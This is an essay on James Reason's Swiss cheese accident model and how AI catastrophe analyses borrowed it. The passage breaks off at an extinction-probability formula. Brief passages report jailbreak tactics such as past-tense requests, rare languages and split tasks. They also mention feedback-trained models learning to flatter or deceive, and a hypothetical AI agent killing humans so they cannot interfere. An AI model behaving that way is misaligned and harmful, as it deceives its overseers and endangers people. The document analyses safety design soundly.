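# Defense in depth, the Swiss cheese model and safe-design principles in analyses of AI catastrophe

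## Reason's accident model: layers, holes and the decisions behind them

Defense in depth means protecting people against a hazard with several safeguards, so that harm requires more than one to fail. The Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of how such protection fails. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when a hazard passes through holes in all the slices. James Reason (1938–2025), a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model from the late 1980s to 2000 with help from an engineer and an accident investigator. The model spread from nuclear power and aviation to hospitals, and writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence have since adopted it.

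Reason's accident model has two parts. The first describes layers of defense and the holes in them. The second explains where the holes come from, which Reason attributed mostly to decisions that designers and managers made long before any operator made an error. A simple drawing can show the layers and holes but not their origins, so it is possible to borrow the drawing without the explanation. Judging whether AI risk analysts did so requires a clear understanding of the original model.

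### The terms, in one kitchen fire

In an invented but ordinary accident, a tenant on the fourth floor is heating oil in a pan when the doorbell rings. Because the intercom has not worked for a year, the tenant runs downstairs to let in a courier, and the oil catches fire. The smoke alarm does not sound because the tenant took out its battery months ago. The landlord had mounted the alarm above the stove, where making toast set it off. The kitchen door, which could have held the smoke back, is open.

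The hazard is the hot oil, the thing that can do harm. The layers are the measures between the oil and the rest of the home: a cook who watches the pan, an alarm and a door. A layer can be a device, a person or a rule. A hole is a weakness in a layer that lets the hazard pass, such as the missing battery. Leaving the pan was an active failure, which is an unsafe act that has an immediate effect and is committed by someone in direct contact with the system. A latent condition is a weakness that an earlier decision created and that was present before any accident. The landlord created two latent conditions by putting off the intercom repair and by choosing to put the alarm above the stove.

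The battery is harder to classify. The tenant removed it, but this did no harm for months, and the alarm's position made its removal likely. Such cases are common in real accidents. An investigator who looked no further than the tenant would write "left pan unattended" and recommend a leaflet. The next tenant would get the leaflet, but the intercom would still be dead and the alarm would still be above the stove.

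### Lines of defense, from armies to reactors

The idea of layered defenses is much older than Reason's model, and engineers took it from the military. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), places its origin "early in history", as a way to slow an advancing enemy with several lines of defense instead of a single strong one. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) dates it to the trenches of the First World War. Both trace its nuclear use to a 1957 report by the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, on the possible effects of a major reactor accident. The Commission wrote that even if a run of failures destroyed the reactor core, the public would face no hazard "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

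Drouin justifies defense in depth as a way to compensate for what designers don't know. Designers plan for every accident they can conceive of, but something else may still happen, or a foreseen event may take an unforeseen course. For the same reason, regulators require measures to limit damage as well as measures to prevent accidents. In a reactor, the layers might begin with flood-tight doors and earthquake-resistant buildings, continue with emergency cooling and a leak-tight containment, and end with emergency plans for the people living nearby. International nuclear bodies sort such measures into five levels.

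Drouin and colleagues reviewed the NRC's own documents from the 1950s onward and found that the meaning of defense in depth varied to suit each document. More important for what came later, defense in depth is a rule for designers. It gives them a reason to add layers and keep them separate, but it does not explain why several layers failed on the same day in installations that had plenty of them.

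### Resident pathogens

Reason came to that problem through his own absent-mindedness. In the early 1970s he spooned cat food into his teapot while a hungry cat howled nearby. As Flight Safety Australia's *This man may have saved your life* recounts, he concluded that the slip was neither intentional nor random. He began collecting everyday errors made by himself, his wife and his students, and sorted unsafe acts into slips and lapses (a sound plan badly carried out), mistakes (a faulty plan) and violations (a rule knowingly broken).

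Several disasters followed in the 1980s, including the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Chernobyl, the King's Cross underground fire and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge. Reason (1990) writes in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that the official inquiries into the ferry and the fire were unusual because they treated front-line staff less as the cause of the disaster than as people who had inherited defects created by poor design, conflicting goals and bad management.

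Reason called these defects latent failures. In a paper for a World Bank workshop in 1988, he compared them to resident pathogens, germs that a body can carry for years before some outside stress turns them into disease. Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), a history of the model, list the hypotheses he drew from the comparison. The more pathogens a system carries, the more likely an accident is. Complex systems can hold more pathogens than simple ones, though a simple system with poor defenses needs fewer to fail. People higher in an organization can generate more pathogens. Pathogens can be detected in advance, but the specific slip that will trigger an accident can seldom be predicted. Reason concluded that safety specialists should put more effort into finding latent failures and less into preventing individual errors.

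Reason's numerical support came from the American nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analyzed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52 percent of them to human performance, 33 percent to design and 7 percent to manufacturing. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of the total. This equals the share that the institute had filed under failure to follow procedures, which made up 16 percent of the human performance problems. If his estimate comes from that category, it attributes every error filed under lack of training or miscommunication to the organization. That may be the right way to count them, but the estimate then partly reflects Reason's thesis and can do little to confirm it.

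Reason wrote that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and would prove worthless if investigators could recognize latent failures only in hindsight, one accident at a time. It needed general indicators, something like a white cell count for organizations, and evidence that these indicators correlated with accidents across many kinds of system. Such evidence is hard to get for any new technology, because there are few past accidents to check an indicator against.

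### Wreathall's planes and Reason's holes

Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched the model on a paper napkin in a pub one evening in 1987. They had met in 1981 at a conference on human error prompted by the Three Mile Island reactor accident. At the time of the sketch, Reason was struggling with his book on error, and it seemed to him that nobody could explain what went wrong until they could say what ought to go right. Larouzee and Le Coze quote his recollection of the evening: "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put in the holes."

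Wreathall drew the model's planes from the nuclear industry's habit of thinking in successive barriers, and Reason drew its holes from the study of error and the pathogen metaphor. *From theory to practice*, a study based on 2014 interviews with both men, attributes the model's success more to the two men developing its ideas together than to industry adopting a psychologist's work.

In the version that Reason published in 1990, most of the planes are not safeguards at all. They are the five elements that any productive organization needs, standing one behind the other:

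- Decision makers: the system's designers and senior executives, who set goals for production and safety and divide up money, equipment, people and time.
- Line management: the departments that carry out those decisions, such as operations, training and maintenance.
- Preconditions: reliable equipment and a skilled, alert, motivated workforce.
- Productive activities: what people and machines actually do, and when.
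- Defenses: the safeguards against foreseeable injury, damage or costly outages.

Only the fifth plane is a layer in the nuclear sense. The other four represent the organization's ordinary work, and their holes are poor decisions, thin staffing, tired workers and unsafe acts. A decision to save on training may appear on the shop floor as time pressure, ignorance of the system or failure to perceive a danger, and each of these can lead to countless different unsafe acts. Time pressure can also come from poor scheduling, bad procedures or neglected maintenance. Reason distinguished general failure types from the particular tokens they produce. Repairing a type can remove a whole class of tokens, while preventing one unsafe act from recurring removes only that token, and the next will probably be different.

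Reason argued that executives can make decisions that weaken safety without being malicious or incompetent. Money spent on production has fairly certain results, and news of success comes back quickly. Money spent on safety has uncertain results, at least in the short term, and the feedback is sparse, mostly negative and often misleading until there is a serious accident. Executives may also filter out bad news by blaming a poor safety record on careless operators. Reason added that they often reinforce this view by listing the safety devices and procedures already in place. Such a list of layers can help keep attention away from the decisions that make holes in them.

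In this account, layers protect a system against single faults, but elaborate defenses also make it harder for the people who run the system to understand it. Delayed-action failures can then accumulate behind the defenses.

The Herald of Free Enterprise fits the scheme well. A strange combination of active failures led the crew to leave harbor with the bow doors open. The ship also lay nose-down, because the tide was unusually high and the docking facilities did not suit it. The earlier causes were an overworked and undermanned crew and strong pressure from management to keep to the schedule for docking at Dover. Chernobyl fits slightly differently. The test plan required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling, so whoever wrote it had opened a hole before the test began. The operators then removed the remaining defenses as they improvised with an unstable reactor.

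### Two effects of a latent condition, and two questions after an accident

Reason kept revising the model through the 1990s. On Wreathall's advice, he replaced "latent failure" with "latent condition", a change that Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* dates to 1997. With the new term, an investigator can trace a weakness to a decision without having to show that the decision was wrong. For example, a hospital that moves nurses from the night shift to a crowded day clinic may be choosing sensibly among bad options, but the move still leaves the night shift short of nurses.

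*Human error*, a three-page article that Reason published in the British Medical Journal (BMJ) in March 2000, distinguishes two effects of latent conditions. They provoke errors at the front line, because people who are rushed, tired, inexperienced or short of staff and equipment make more mistakes. They also open lasting holes in the defenses, such as alarms nobody trusts, procedures nobody can follow, and flaws in design or construction. In the kitchen, the dead intercom drew the cook away from the pan, and the badly placed alarm left the home without a working detector.

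Long-lasting holes can cause an accident without any unsafe act at the front line. Reason came to this view from accident reports, including Challenger's, and in a 1993 version of the diagram he drew a separate path from management decisions directly to the barriers. Hopkins (2023) makes the same point in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, arguing that no unsafe act by either crew contributed to the Challenger and Columbia disasters and that managers had made the important decisions before launch.

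The distinction also affects what a safety program should work on. Active failures usually have short-lived effects and are hard to foresee in detail. Latent conditions may persist for years, which prolongs the danger but also gives inspectors time to find them. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes. People can swat them one by one, but more will come, so it is better to build stronger defenses and drain the swamps where they breed.

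When something goes wrong, Reason wrote, the important issue is "how and why the defences failed", not who blundered. An investigator establishes how by checking each layer in turn for what let the hazard pass, such as the missing battery or the open bow doors. Establishing why means finding what made each hole, which usually leads to a decision and to someone who could have decided differently. The landlord could have moved the alarm, and the ferry's managers could have given the crew more people or more time.

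Investigators can answer the first question thoroughly without ever getting to the second. Their report will be accurate and its recommendations will close the holes it describes, but the conditions that produced those holes will remain and could produce others.

### How managers disappeared from the picture

Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in Canberra, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s after seeing a 1990 version of Reason's diagram that had round holes. The safety specialist Graham Edkins told Flight Safety Australia that the bureau's 1991 investigation of a near collision at Sydney Airport was the first aviation inquiry anywhere to apply the model.

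Larouzee and Le Coze, and Hopkins, describe successive versions of Reason's diagram. Management appears in the earlier versions but is missing from the two that became famous.

| Version | What the drawing shows | Where management stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Five planes, from decision makers to defenses | The first two planes |
| 1993 | Latent errors spreading through an organization toward its barriers | At the start, with a separate path straight to the barriers |
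| 1995 | A vertical chart with one route through human error and another through failed barriers | Among the organizational processes at the top |
| 1997, elaborated | A row of barriers above a triangle of causes | In the triangle, as organizational factors |
| 1997, streamlined | Slices, with some holes marked as active failures and others as latent conditions | Absent; the holes have no source |
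| 2000 (BMJ) | Slices, with an arrow from "Hazards" to "Losses" | Absent |

Both 1997 drawings appeared in the same book, five pages apart. Hopkins thinks the streamlined one became better known because it looks more like cheese. He considers it the less helpful of the two because it doesn't show where latent conditions or unsafe acts come from.

Reason simplified the model again for the BMJ in 2000 because he was writing for doctors, who knew less about human-factors research than people in aviation or nuclear power did. The article's text keeps nearly all of the model, including active failures, latent conditions and their two effects, and the designers and top managers whose decisions create those conditions. The figure has two labels and a straight arrow, which later critics took as a sign that the model treats accidents as linear. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that the figure doesn't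 distinguish active failures from latent conditions. In the 1990 version, four of the five planes represented parts of an organization and the fifth represented its defenses. In the 2000 version every slice is a defense, which leaves no place for management in the row.

The account of Chernobyl also became slightly narrower. The 1990 paper partly blamed the test plan for the disabled cooling system. In the BMJ article, Reason writes that the operators switched off one safety system after another in violation of procedure. He doesn't mention the test plan, although elsewhere he notes the Soviet Union's lack of a reporting culture.

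In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) tested what people understand from the picture alone by showing it, with every label hidden, to health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Most understood that a slice is a barrier and a hole a failure. Only 30 percent identified an active error as one of the holes, according to Larouzee and Le Coze, and few saw that a hole could stand for a latent condition as well as an unsafe act. The respondents had no text in front of them, so the survey cannot show what readers of Reason's article believe. But the picture is often shown without its text. Perneger quotes a safety expert who once watched six conference speakers in a row show Swiss cheese diagrams.

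In Perneger's own summary of the model, the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they happen to line up. Reason did write that holes open, shut and move about, and that chance plays a part in the local circumstances that trigger an accident. But he did not think the holes themselves were random, and he used the pathogen metaphor to show where to look for them.

The slices are now read in two ways. In *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), each slice is a barrier or precaution against a particular hazard. For surgery on the wrong side of the body, the slices include a rule that the surgeon marks the correct site on first meeting the patient and a second check of the mark in the operating room. *Understanding the "Swiss Cheese Model" and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues,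 2022) stays closer to the 1990 version and spreads the barriers over four levels of the system, starting with unsafe acts and their preconditions. Flight Safety Australia illustrates a similar four-level scheme with an airliner: a forgotten checklist item, a tired crew, a roster that pairs two inexperienced pilots, and an airline culture that prizes on-time departure. After an accident, someone who reads the slices as barriers will look for another check to add, while someone who reads them as levels of an organization will also look into decisions such as the roster and the people who made them.

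## What AI risk documents took from the model

Four questions help show how much of Reason's model a document took: which layers it names, what it gives as the cause of the holes, whether its version of the model includes managers' decisions, and whether it proposes looking for latent conditions before an accident. Anyone who has seen the drawing can answer the first, but the other answers depend on Reason's explanation of the holes.

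Several AI documents discuss managers at some length and the Swiss cheese model a few pages away, but don't connect the two.

### A chapter on organizations and its technical picture

Of these texts, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses organizations most fully. Written at the Center for AI Safety for a wide audience, it sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Its fourth chapter covers organizational risks, meaning accidents arising from complex AI systems and from the companies that build them.

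They open with the 1986 loss of Challenger and use it to argue that disasters can happen without a race. The space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then, but NASA launched despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws because a "launch culture" put launch pace ahead of safety. This is close to Reason's account, since the pressure came from the organization's own schedule and existed long before launch day.

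Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, disclosed an even clearer latent condition. Before 1977, the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. The lock was a layer of defense and may have been mechanically sound, but the choice of code created a hole in it that existed whether or not any launch officer ever made a mistake.

In other cases, the chapter examines only the active failure. OpenAI researchers were training a model to give helpful, uplifting responses when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody halted it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the incident to show how much damage one bug can do. They don't ask why nobody was watching the run or why no automatic check stopped it. Reason would probably have started with those questions.

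Their account of Chernobyl falls somewhere in between. They first attribute the disaster to an inadequately prepared night shift that mishandled a safety test. Later in the chapter, they mention flaws in the reactor's design and badly prepared operating procedures. Reason's 1990 and 2000 accounts of the accident differ in much the same way.

The chapter also contains an invented story that could illustrate Reason's 1990 paper. An AI company's chief risk officer, hired only to satisfy a regulation, warns that the company's safeguards against misuse are too weak for its next model. The other executives answer that competitors do less and that research will improve the safeguards before release. The officer reluctantly signs off. After the release, a hacker uses the model against a large bank and gets further than any hacker before, and the company stops the model from giving that particular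 kind of help. When the executives plan a still larger model, the officer objects, is overruled again and resigns. A non-disparagement agreement keeps the public from learning why. The next risk officer is more agreeable, and terrorists use the larger model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

An investigator who asked how the defenses failed would find that a determined user could get past the safeguards, and one who asked why would find that executives had overruled the risk officer in meetings. Nobody at the front line does anything wrong in this story. The company's patch also repeats the mistake that Reason warned about, since it fixes one specific failure (a "token") without addressing the general kind of failure behind it (the "type").

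The Swiss cheese model appears shortly before this story and has a different purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce it with the words "In addition to human factors" and classify it as a safe design principle. Their caption reads: "The Swiss cheese model shows how technical factors can improve organizational safety." They turn Reason's explanation of accidents into advice to have several safeguards. They describe the holes as "individual weaknesses" that the strengths of other layers make up for, and they do not trace the holes to anyone's decision. A diagram on the previous page shows corporations as part of the wider system that needs attention, but nothing links it to the next picture, which shows the layers.

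### Safety culture as one slice among five

Hendrycks and colleagues name safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency as the slices. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats danger. Red teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

By Reason's explanation, a poor culture adds holes to every slice, because culture affects the people who run all the other safeguards. This is worse than losing one slice of five, which is what the picture implies if it is read as a row of barriers. If executives treat safety as "box-ticking", a phrase from the same chapter, the red team may get a week where it needed a month, security staff may grant exceptions to whoever is in a hurry, and engineers may learn to close anomaly alerts unread.

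The chapter describes one such effect in its discussion of culture, where it warns of alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to warnings because there are so many. Alarm fatigue is a hole in the detection layer that an organization makes through its own habits. Neither the figure nor the paragraph that explains it mentions this connection.

Culture can also act as a slice. An engineer who refuses to approve a launch can block harm as a locked door does, and the risk officer in the story nearly did so. The list is therefore defensible, but it misleads readers who assume that the other four slices would be unaffected if culture failed.

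Reason's BMJ article instead presents culture as the means by which an organization finds its holes. He argued that nobody can discover the traps that catch people again and again without reports of near misses and minor incidents. Staff will make such reports only if they trust managers to distinguish blameless errors from blameworthy acts. He also discussed high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous operations for long periods with very few accidents, and thought their most important feature was a shared preoccupation with failure.

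Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss these organizations and emphasize the same trait. Such organizations study anomalies and near misses, look for dangers that have not yet appeared, and practice responding to surprises. These practices are ways of finding latent conditions before an accident, although the chapter does not use the term "latent conditions". It cautions that AI companies would need to go beyond these practices.

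Some of the chapter's recommendations also address how companies make decisions. Each company would have a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reports to the board. Before training a model, it would have to show that "the procedures used to make future company decisions are sound". An outsider who examined those procedures would be inspecting the first of Reason's 1990 planes, the decision makers. The chapter covers the layers separately, in a short list of design principles for AI laboratories.

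On the whole, the chapter is a counterexample to the claim that AI writers took only the picture. It also includes most of the explanation, whether taken directly or by way of other accident researchers, but places it outside the model, so anyone who copies just the figure into a slide deck will leave the explanation out.

### Three editions of an international report

The International AI Safety Report began with a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it, and some 30 countries nominate experts to advise on it. The Swiss cheese model was already in the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Mazeika was in the writing group for that edition, and its acknowledgments thank Hendrycks. They may have introduced the model to the report, though their involvement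 doesn't prove that they did.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends overlapping layers of defense and adds that people sometimes call this the "Swiss cheese model of defence in depth". The phrase combines the designers' rule of layering defenses with Reason's theory of how accidents happen, but the report adopts only the rule.

Its main example is infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce the risk of infection substantially, though none of them works perfectly alone. A version of the Swiss cheese picture that circulated widely during the COVID-19 pandemic used the same example. The example is easy to understand, but it changes what a hole represents. Masks leak because of how they fit on faces, and vaccines protect some people better than others, so the holes look like natural limits of the tools. Readers have no reason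 to look for management decisions behind the holes, because the example includes none, such as ordering cheaper masks or cancelling fitting sessions.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues repeat the example and credit it to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 machine learning paper by Hendrycks, Carlini and others. For their definition of defense in depth, they cite a review of countermeasures against attacks on AI systems and a paper on cybersecurity. They credit the cheese diagram to their own report. None of these citations is to Reason, and in this edition at least, the idea came through computer science. The January 2025 edition cites the same source for the cheese phrase and the infection example, which again suggests public health as the source.

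In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues broadened the layers, defining defense in depth as a combination of "technical, organisational, and societal measures" across development and deployment. One system might combine a safety-trained model, input and output filters, and content monitors. Other layers lie outside the company, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. Organizational measures are now explicitly a layer, as safety culture was for Hendrycks.

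The caption under the 2026 diagram attributes the holes to "flaws in individual layers". A later table goes through the safeguards one by one and describes their flaws:

- Training on human feedback can teach a model to flatter or deceive the people whose approval it seeks.
- Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks, leaves some attacks that still work.
- Developers who remove dangerous material from training data make errors in choosing what to remove.
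- Filters need extra computing power, and some attacks get past them.

Each flaw in the table belongs to a technique. The table helps an engineer choose between safeguards, but it would not help anyone find out why a particular company's filter was weaker than it could have been.

Other parts of the same edition help answer that question. A section on obstacles to policy explains that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful rivals, and that outsiders would bear many of the harms. This adds competition to Reason's argument about production and safety. Bengio and colleagues also put risk governance, meaning the assignment of responsibility and oversight, at the center of their diagram of risk management because it helps the other parts work. But they present it as a support for the safeguards and do not discuss the possibility that the people who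 govern may be weakening them.

The passage on leadership became weaker between editions. The January 2025 edition stated that risk management practices "require commitment from organisational leadership". The 2026 edition says that leadership commitment and incentives are "often relevant to how risk management policies operate in practice". This change moves the text slightly further from Reason, though the editors may just have wanted to avoid sounding as if they were making a recommendation, since the 2026 edition disclaims specific policy recommendations.

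The 2025 edition also took organizational thinking from some of Reason's critics. Its section on lessons from other fields cites books by Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker for the view that accidents can have more complex causes than broken components or chains of events. The Swiss cheese model appears slightly later in the same section, without any reference back to this view. The 2026 edition keeps the view mainly in one table row, on methods that trace how people, processes and parts of a system can combine to create a hazard.

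Both editions describe tools that could find latent conditions early. Those in the 2026 edition include audits of whether an organization follows its own procedures, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. The 2025 edition also recommends separating the people who own a risk from those who oversee it and those who audit it, partly to manage conflicts of interest. The 2026 edition defines incident reporting as covering cases in which AI "has caused direct or indirect harm", which makes it a weaker tool for finding latent conditions. That definition would exclude near misses, which Reason valued because they reveal a hole before anyone gets hurt.

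### Cybersecurity writers and AI developers

The cybersecurity paper that Bengio and colleagues cite is *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024). It explicitly borrows defense in depth from nuclear safety and computer security, and lists similar approaches in other industries: layers of prevention in chemical plants, the "web of prevention" in biosecurity, the safety philosophy of nuclear weapon designers, and the Swiss cheese model in aviation. The list treats the Swiss cheese model as aviation's name for layering. The paper also quotes the nuclear regulator's definition of defense in depth, which includes access controls, physical barriers, diverse safety functions and emergency response. That definition presents layers as compensation for human and machine failures, without specifying where those failures come from.

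*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether AI safety techniques would fail together. It accurately describes the holes in the model as "conditions in which the protection fails", but does not explain what causes those conditions, even though it cites Reason's BMJ article and Larouzee and Le Coze's history of the model.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have also adopted defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* reports that OpenAI's post "How we think about safety and alignment" lists it among the company's core principles. The January 2025 edition of the international report describes a 2024 policy in which Anthropic promised a series of defensive layers against misuse once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain, make or use chemical,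 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues write that many safety documents refer to defense in depth, and cite as an example Anthropic's 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which the company requires for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

These promises are part of frontier safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage severe risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues summarize twelve of these frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Most use if-then commitments, under which the developer adds certain safeguards or stops if a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires security controls and safeguards at the "High" level and a halt to further development at the "Critical" level until stronger ones are in place. Google DeepMind's framework covers misuse,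 automated machine-learning research and misalignment, and sets alert thresholds meant to give early warning.

Every risk listed in the twelve summaries is something that a model might do or that someone might do with it. The lists include weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, discrimination and loss of control, but no condition of the company itself. An if-then commitment therefore covers new hazards but not weakening in the layers of defense, which are assumed to be sound. If a developer moves half of its evaluation staff to a product launch, its tests for dangerous capabilities become less thorough. But no model has become more capable, so none crosses a threshold and the commitment triggers no change in safeguards.

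Managers usually appear in these frameworks as people who give permission. NVIDIA's framework has five risk levels. At the second-highest, the leader of a business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment, and at the highest, an independent committee must approve it. This approval is another slice that can stop a bad release, but the person who gives it may also have set the release date.

Some researchers have noticed the gap. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a paper by Robinson, Murray and others titled *Why Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Need to Include Risk Governance*. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) cites Reason's 1990 paper on latent human failures. The citation shows that people who assess the frameworks knew of Reason's fuller account, but not how far the rubric's criteria follow that paper.

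*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is a stranger counterexample. It treats AI developers' organizational practices as hazards in their own right, which is much of what Reason argued, yet it dismisses the Swiss cheese model as one in which "failure is assumed to be random". That description fits Perneger's summary of the model better than Reason's own.

### The texts compared

The table separates what each text includes in its version of the model from what it discusses elsewhere. For the cybersecurity paper and the paper on alignment strategies, the table covers only their definitions of layered defense. The row on developers is based on the summaries in the 2026 international report.

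| Text | Layers | Cause of the holes | Managers' decisions | Finding latent conditions early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, chapter 4 | Safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security, transparency | In the model, "individual weaknesses"; elsewhere, a "launch culture" and poor maintenance | Outside the model, at length | Yes, outside the model: "near misses", internal audit, review of decision procedures |
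| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | "vaccines, masks, and hand-washing"; for AI, controls on training data, equipment and reagents | None given; a layer simply "fails" | Separate passage: "commitment from organisational leadership" | In part: audits and employees "alerting authorities to dangerous risks" |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | "technical, organisational, and societal measures" | "flaws in individual layers" | Separate passages on governance, leadership and competition | In part: audits, whistleblower protection, analysis of the whole system |
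| Ee and colleagues | "access controls, physical barriers", diverse safety functions, emergency response | Failures of people and machines | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
| *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* | "multiple protections against safety failure" | "conditions in which the protection fails" | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
| Twelve developers' frameworks | Security controls, monitoring, limits on access and release | Not addressed; attention goes to dangerous capabilities | As approvers: "business unit leader approval" | Tests look for capabilities in models, not weaknesses in the company |

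Every version of the model in the table includes layers, but none traces the holes to managers' decisions. The two editions of the international report and the chapter by Hendrycks and colleagues discuss those decisions separately from the model.

### Holes that no manager made

AI writers may have had good reasons to leave managers out of their accounts. Reason developed his model mainly from accidents in which the hazard had no intentions, such as the flooding of the Herald of Free Enterprise through an open door. An account of AI misuse should mention the attacker, because a person who wants an AI model's help with a crime will try one approach after another until a safeguard fails. Bengio and colleagues list approaches that have worked: putting a harmful request in the past tense, writing it in a language that is rare in the training data, or breaking the task into harmless-looking steps.

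The layers also have holes because researchers still cannot reliably train an AI model to behave as its developers intend, or explain why it gives a particular answer. Engineers understand nuclear reactors well, by contrast, so a plant's operators can usually close a hole once they decide to pay for it. Even an AI company that spent generously and was patient would have holes in its layers, so careless executives are not to blame for all of them.

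At least for AI, both points weaken Reason's claim that most holes begin with management. Management still plays a part, because someone decides to release a system that depends on a layer with a hole nobody knows how to close. That decision may be reasonable and still create a latent condition.

Many holes also have both scientific and managerial causes. Bengio and colleagues report that red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. They add that flaws often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. Someone at the company usually sets those limits, often well before anyone attacks the model. By Reason's definition, a red team with too little time or access is a latent condition. The cheese diagram appears shortly after this discussion, and its caption mentions only flaws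 in the layers.

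## Prevention, response and resilience against human extinction

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), then at the University of Oxford, put the layers of defense around the whole human species, whereas the safeguards in AI companies' documents mostly surround a single model. The researchers ask why so many harmful and unprecedented events carry essentially no risk of killing everyone. They argue that to cause extinction, a damaging process has to start, grow into a global catastrophe, and then either reach everybody or leave the survivors unable to recover. Prevention can stop it at the first stage, response at the second and resilience at the third.

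Each layer exists to some extent without anyone planning it. People tend to expand activities that help them and abandon those that hurt them, so most dangerous processes never become catastrophes. When one does, people may work together to limit the damage. If that fails too, some may survive because people live all over the planet, some spend months out of contact with everyone else, and some have several years of food stored. A few survivors might be enough to rebuild.

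### The classes of risk at each stage

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort the origins of a catastrophe by how many people it takes to cause the harm and what those people know. A natural risk, such as an asteroid strike, takes nobody. Three other kinds of risk involve a fairly small group, which can number up to somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million people and so could be any AI company. In an unseen risk, the group doesn't know that it could cause the harm, which is most plausible with unprecedented technologies. In an accident risk, the group foresees the danger but doesn't want the harm, as when an engineered germ escapes from an experiment despite precautions. In a malicious risk, the group wants the harm, as terrorists might.

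A parallel set of three categories covers harm done by large groups. In a latent risk, many people do damage without knowing it. In a commons risk, they know about the damage but continue because they fail to coordinate, as may be happening with global warming. In a conflict risk, they do harm deliberately, usually as a means to another end, as in war.

At the second stage, the paper classifies risks by how the damage grows. A large risk is already global when anyone can first react to it, as an asteroid impact would be. A leverage risk grows in a few big jumps, often through a system that concentrates power, such as one in which a handful of people could start a nuclear war. A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. Cascades give people the most chances to respond, but they can also undermine the response by damaging trust or communication, looking harmless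 for too long, or moving too fast for institutions to keep up. One of the paper's precautions is not to store the plan for a power outage on computers.

For the last stage, the paper separates disasters that kill everyone (direct risks) from those that remove humanity's long-term ability to survive (indirect risks). Direct risks include ubiquity risks, which are everywhere at once, like a gamma-ray burst; vector risks, which travel with people, like a pandemic with a long incubation period; and agency risks, in which someone deliberately tries to reach every person. Indirect risks include habitat risks, which ruin the environment, as when dust from an impact stops crops from growing for years, and capability risks, which take away something society needs. Civilization might collapse, never recover, and die out in a later disaster that an advanced society could have avoided easily.

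Every risk belongs to one class per stage, as the paper's five examples illustrate:

| Example | How it starts | How it grows | How it reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm triggers a nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
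| A conventional proxy war turns nuclear and civilization never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI agent learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the AI example more speculative than the others. They class it as unseen because nobody then knew of a machine learning algorithm that could behave that way. They class the growth as leverage if a single algorithmic improvement sets it off, but say it might be a fast cascade instead.

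The "unseen" label fits less well now that hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer notes in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). If a company built such an agent by mistake today, it would be closer to an accident risk, because people in the company's field had foreseen the danger. The paper's advice on unseen risks includes scanning for dangers nobody has noticed yet, while for accidents it recommends fail-safe systems, careful routines and, in some cases, giving up an accident-prone technology for a safer one.

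### The product of three probabilities

The paper writes the probability that a given risk causes human extinction within some period as

p = c × g × e

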